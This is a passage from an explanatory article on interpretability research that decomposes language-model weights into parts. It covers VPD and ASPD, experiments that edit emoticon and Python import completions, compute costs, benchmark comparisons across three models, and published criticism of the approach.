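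For "The prince lost his crown", the larger circuit has 160 subcomponents and shares 95 of them with the larger circuit for the "princess" sentence. Running the six-part "prince" circuit on the princess sentence gives "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns. This evidence is tentative because it relies on the kind of small circuit that failed the adversarial test.

Even the circuit of 150 is far from a full explanation, because Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted only its strongest paths. The gradients also measure influence on only a single prompt, and nobody could calculate the model's output from them without running the model.

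### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent really reads one thing and writes another, an engineer should be able to change what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that responded to the opening characters of emoticons and hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. They needed this selectivity because colons have many other uses, so they couldn't link every colon to "o".

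They picked one of the six, uvᵀ, and replaced its output vector:

W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ,

where û is the unembedding vector for "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting uvᵀ deletes the old subcomponent, and −αûvᵀ takes its place. The minus sign is there because v·x happens to be negative at the start of an emoticon. If v·x is −2 and α is 3, for example, the new subcomponent adds 6û to the stream, which pushes the model towards "o".

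The edit made "o" much more likely where the subcomponent was active, but it also changed some other predictions. To judge these side effects, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to make the same change while altering as little else as possible. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed the rest of the text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

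Ordinary training beat the hand edit once it had enough data. The hand edit is still interesting because it needed no training and was the first editing technique the researchers tried. They say they cherry-picked the task because few subcomponents seemed to be involved in it. They measured success only at tokens where the edited subcomponent was important. The other five subcomponents may handle some emoticons too, so the result doesn't show how close the edit came to changing every emoticon.

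Sharkey, who also worked on VPD, and Vigouroux made cleaner edits with a targeted version of the method. Their model had 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting the embeddings. They targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents specific to one line stopped the model from giving that line's completion, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

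They then swapped the u vectors within each of two pairs of subcomponents, leaving the v vectors alone and adjusting the lengths. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is a harder test than removal, because training doesn't reward subcomponents for working after a swap. However, they tried only these two pairs, and they point out that short memorised phrases are easier to edit than general knowledge.

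In the same study, two targeted runs on these lines of Python in the four-layer model produced very similar input vectors despite using different seeds. Some of the differences between full VPD runs may therefore come from the difficulty of decomposing everything at once.

### Tying the parts to activations

The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle to decomposing larger models. VPD processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the four-layer model. But VPD's importance network is about eight times the size of that model, so by a rough count this network alone took around twice as much computation as the original training. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only what the four-layer model uses to predict CSS, a language for styling web pages, which took about 7 percent of the computation for the full decomposition.

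The September 2026 method by Cao and colleagues, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), takes a different route. It learns activation features and rank-one parts together, one part per feature. At each token, the method calculates

ŷ = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …,

where x is the input to the matrix W and each g is 1 if the matching feature is active and 0 if it isn't. Training makes ŷ close to the true output Wx, and also makes the features rebuild the residual stream. Because the training signal comes from the matrix itself, it should hold up better in deep networks than VPD's.

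Cao and colleagues tested the methods on one matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion weights. The table shows how often a language model judge picked out the odd example; guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The transcoder in the second row is a version they treat as a special case of their method.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
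| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD, also trained to match the matrix's output | 43% | 25% | 24% |

VPD's parts were close to meaningless in the two larger models. Tuning may partly explain this, because Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD's penalties and learning rates usually need adjusting for each new model. The transcoder scored about as well as ASPD on Qwen, so much of ASPD's benefit there may come from using activations rather than from the particular way it splits the weights.

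ASPD's parts were also better for editing. The researchers chose a feature in the matrix's output, removed the parts with the strongest estimated effect on it, and divided the change in that feature by the change in the others. On Qwen, the ratio for ASPD's parts was 6.7 times the ratio for randomly chosen parts, while VPD's parts did slightly worse than random ones. ASPD's ratio was still only 0.053, so the edits changed the other features much more than the chosen one.

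The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed in full was GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 parts across 72 matrices. They used these parts to re-examine a well-known circuit for choosing which of two names should complete a sentence. Removing one query part and one key part made an attention head attend much less to the repeated name, as earlier accounts of the circuit would predict. Some parts were less specific than the researchers had hoped. For instance, one part responded to any token after a name, although the circuit depends on detecting the token after a particular name.

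To scale up, ASPD drops VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and withstand removal in any combination. Subtracting a part from the matrix is therefore not guaranteed to remove something that was there, which is why the editing tests are so important. ASPD probably also misses behaviours that never occur in the sample texts, as sparse autoencoders do.

### Criticism and replies

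A commenter on an earlier version of parameter decomposition, the stochastic version by Bushnaq and colleagues, pointed to the toy network whose output matrix the method left as a single block of rank 50. Every MLP output matrix in a transformer also has a direct route to the final scores, so the commenter expected the method to fail on all of them. Later results largely answer this objection. For example, the emoticon subcomponents are in an MLP output matrix, and parameter decomposition separated them from the rest.

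The same commenter doubted that the toy result revealed anything interesting. The method had found which inputs the network reads, but the inputs in that network don't interfere with each other, so the hard part is how 50 neurons produce 100 outputs. The commenter added that, according to other research, the network wasn't computing in superposition. The language model result doesn't settle this, because nobody knows that model's true mechanisms. Only the toy networks have a known answer to check a decomposition against, so it matters whether they are good tests.

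A deeper objection is that mechanisms may not add together in the weights, as with the single weight that doubles two opposite features. A network's mechanisms could be separable without adding together, because the change needed to remove one might depend on which others had already been removed. One reply is that a network can't have more independent mechanisms than weights, even though it can have more features than dimensions, so there are always enough weights for the mechanisms to add together. This seems to show only that training could arrange the weights this way.

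Olah and colleagues regard interference weights as a central obstacle to moving from examples to general explanations, and say that avoiding them was their main reason for studying how a model handles one prompt at a time. The circuits for "her" and for the closing bracket are also accounts of single prompts. VPD's adversarial masks are meant to make such accounts fit together, but Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet combined many accounts into a general one.
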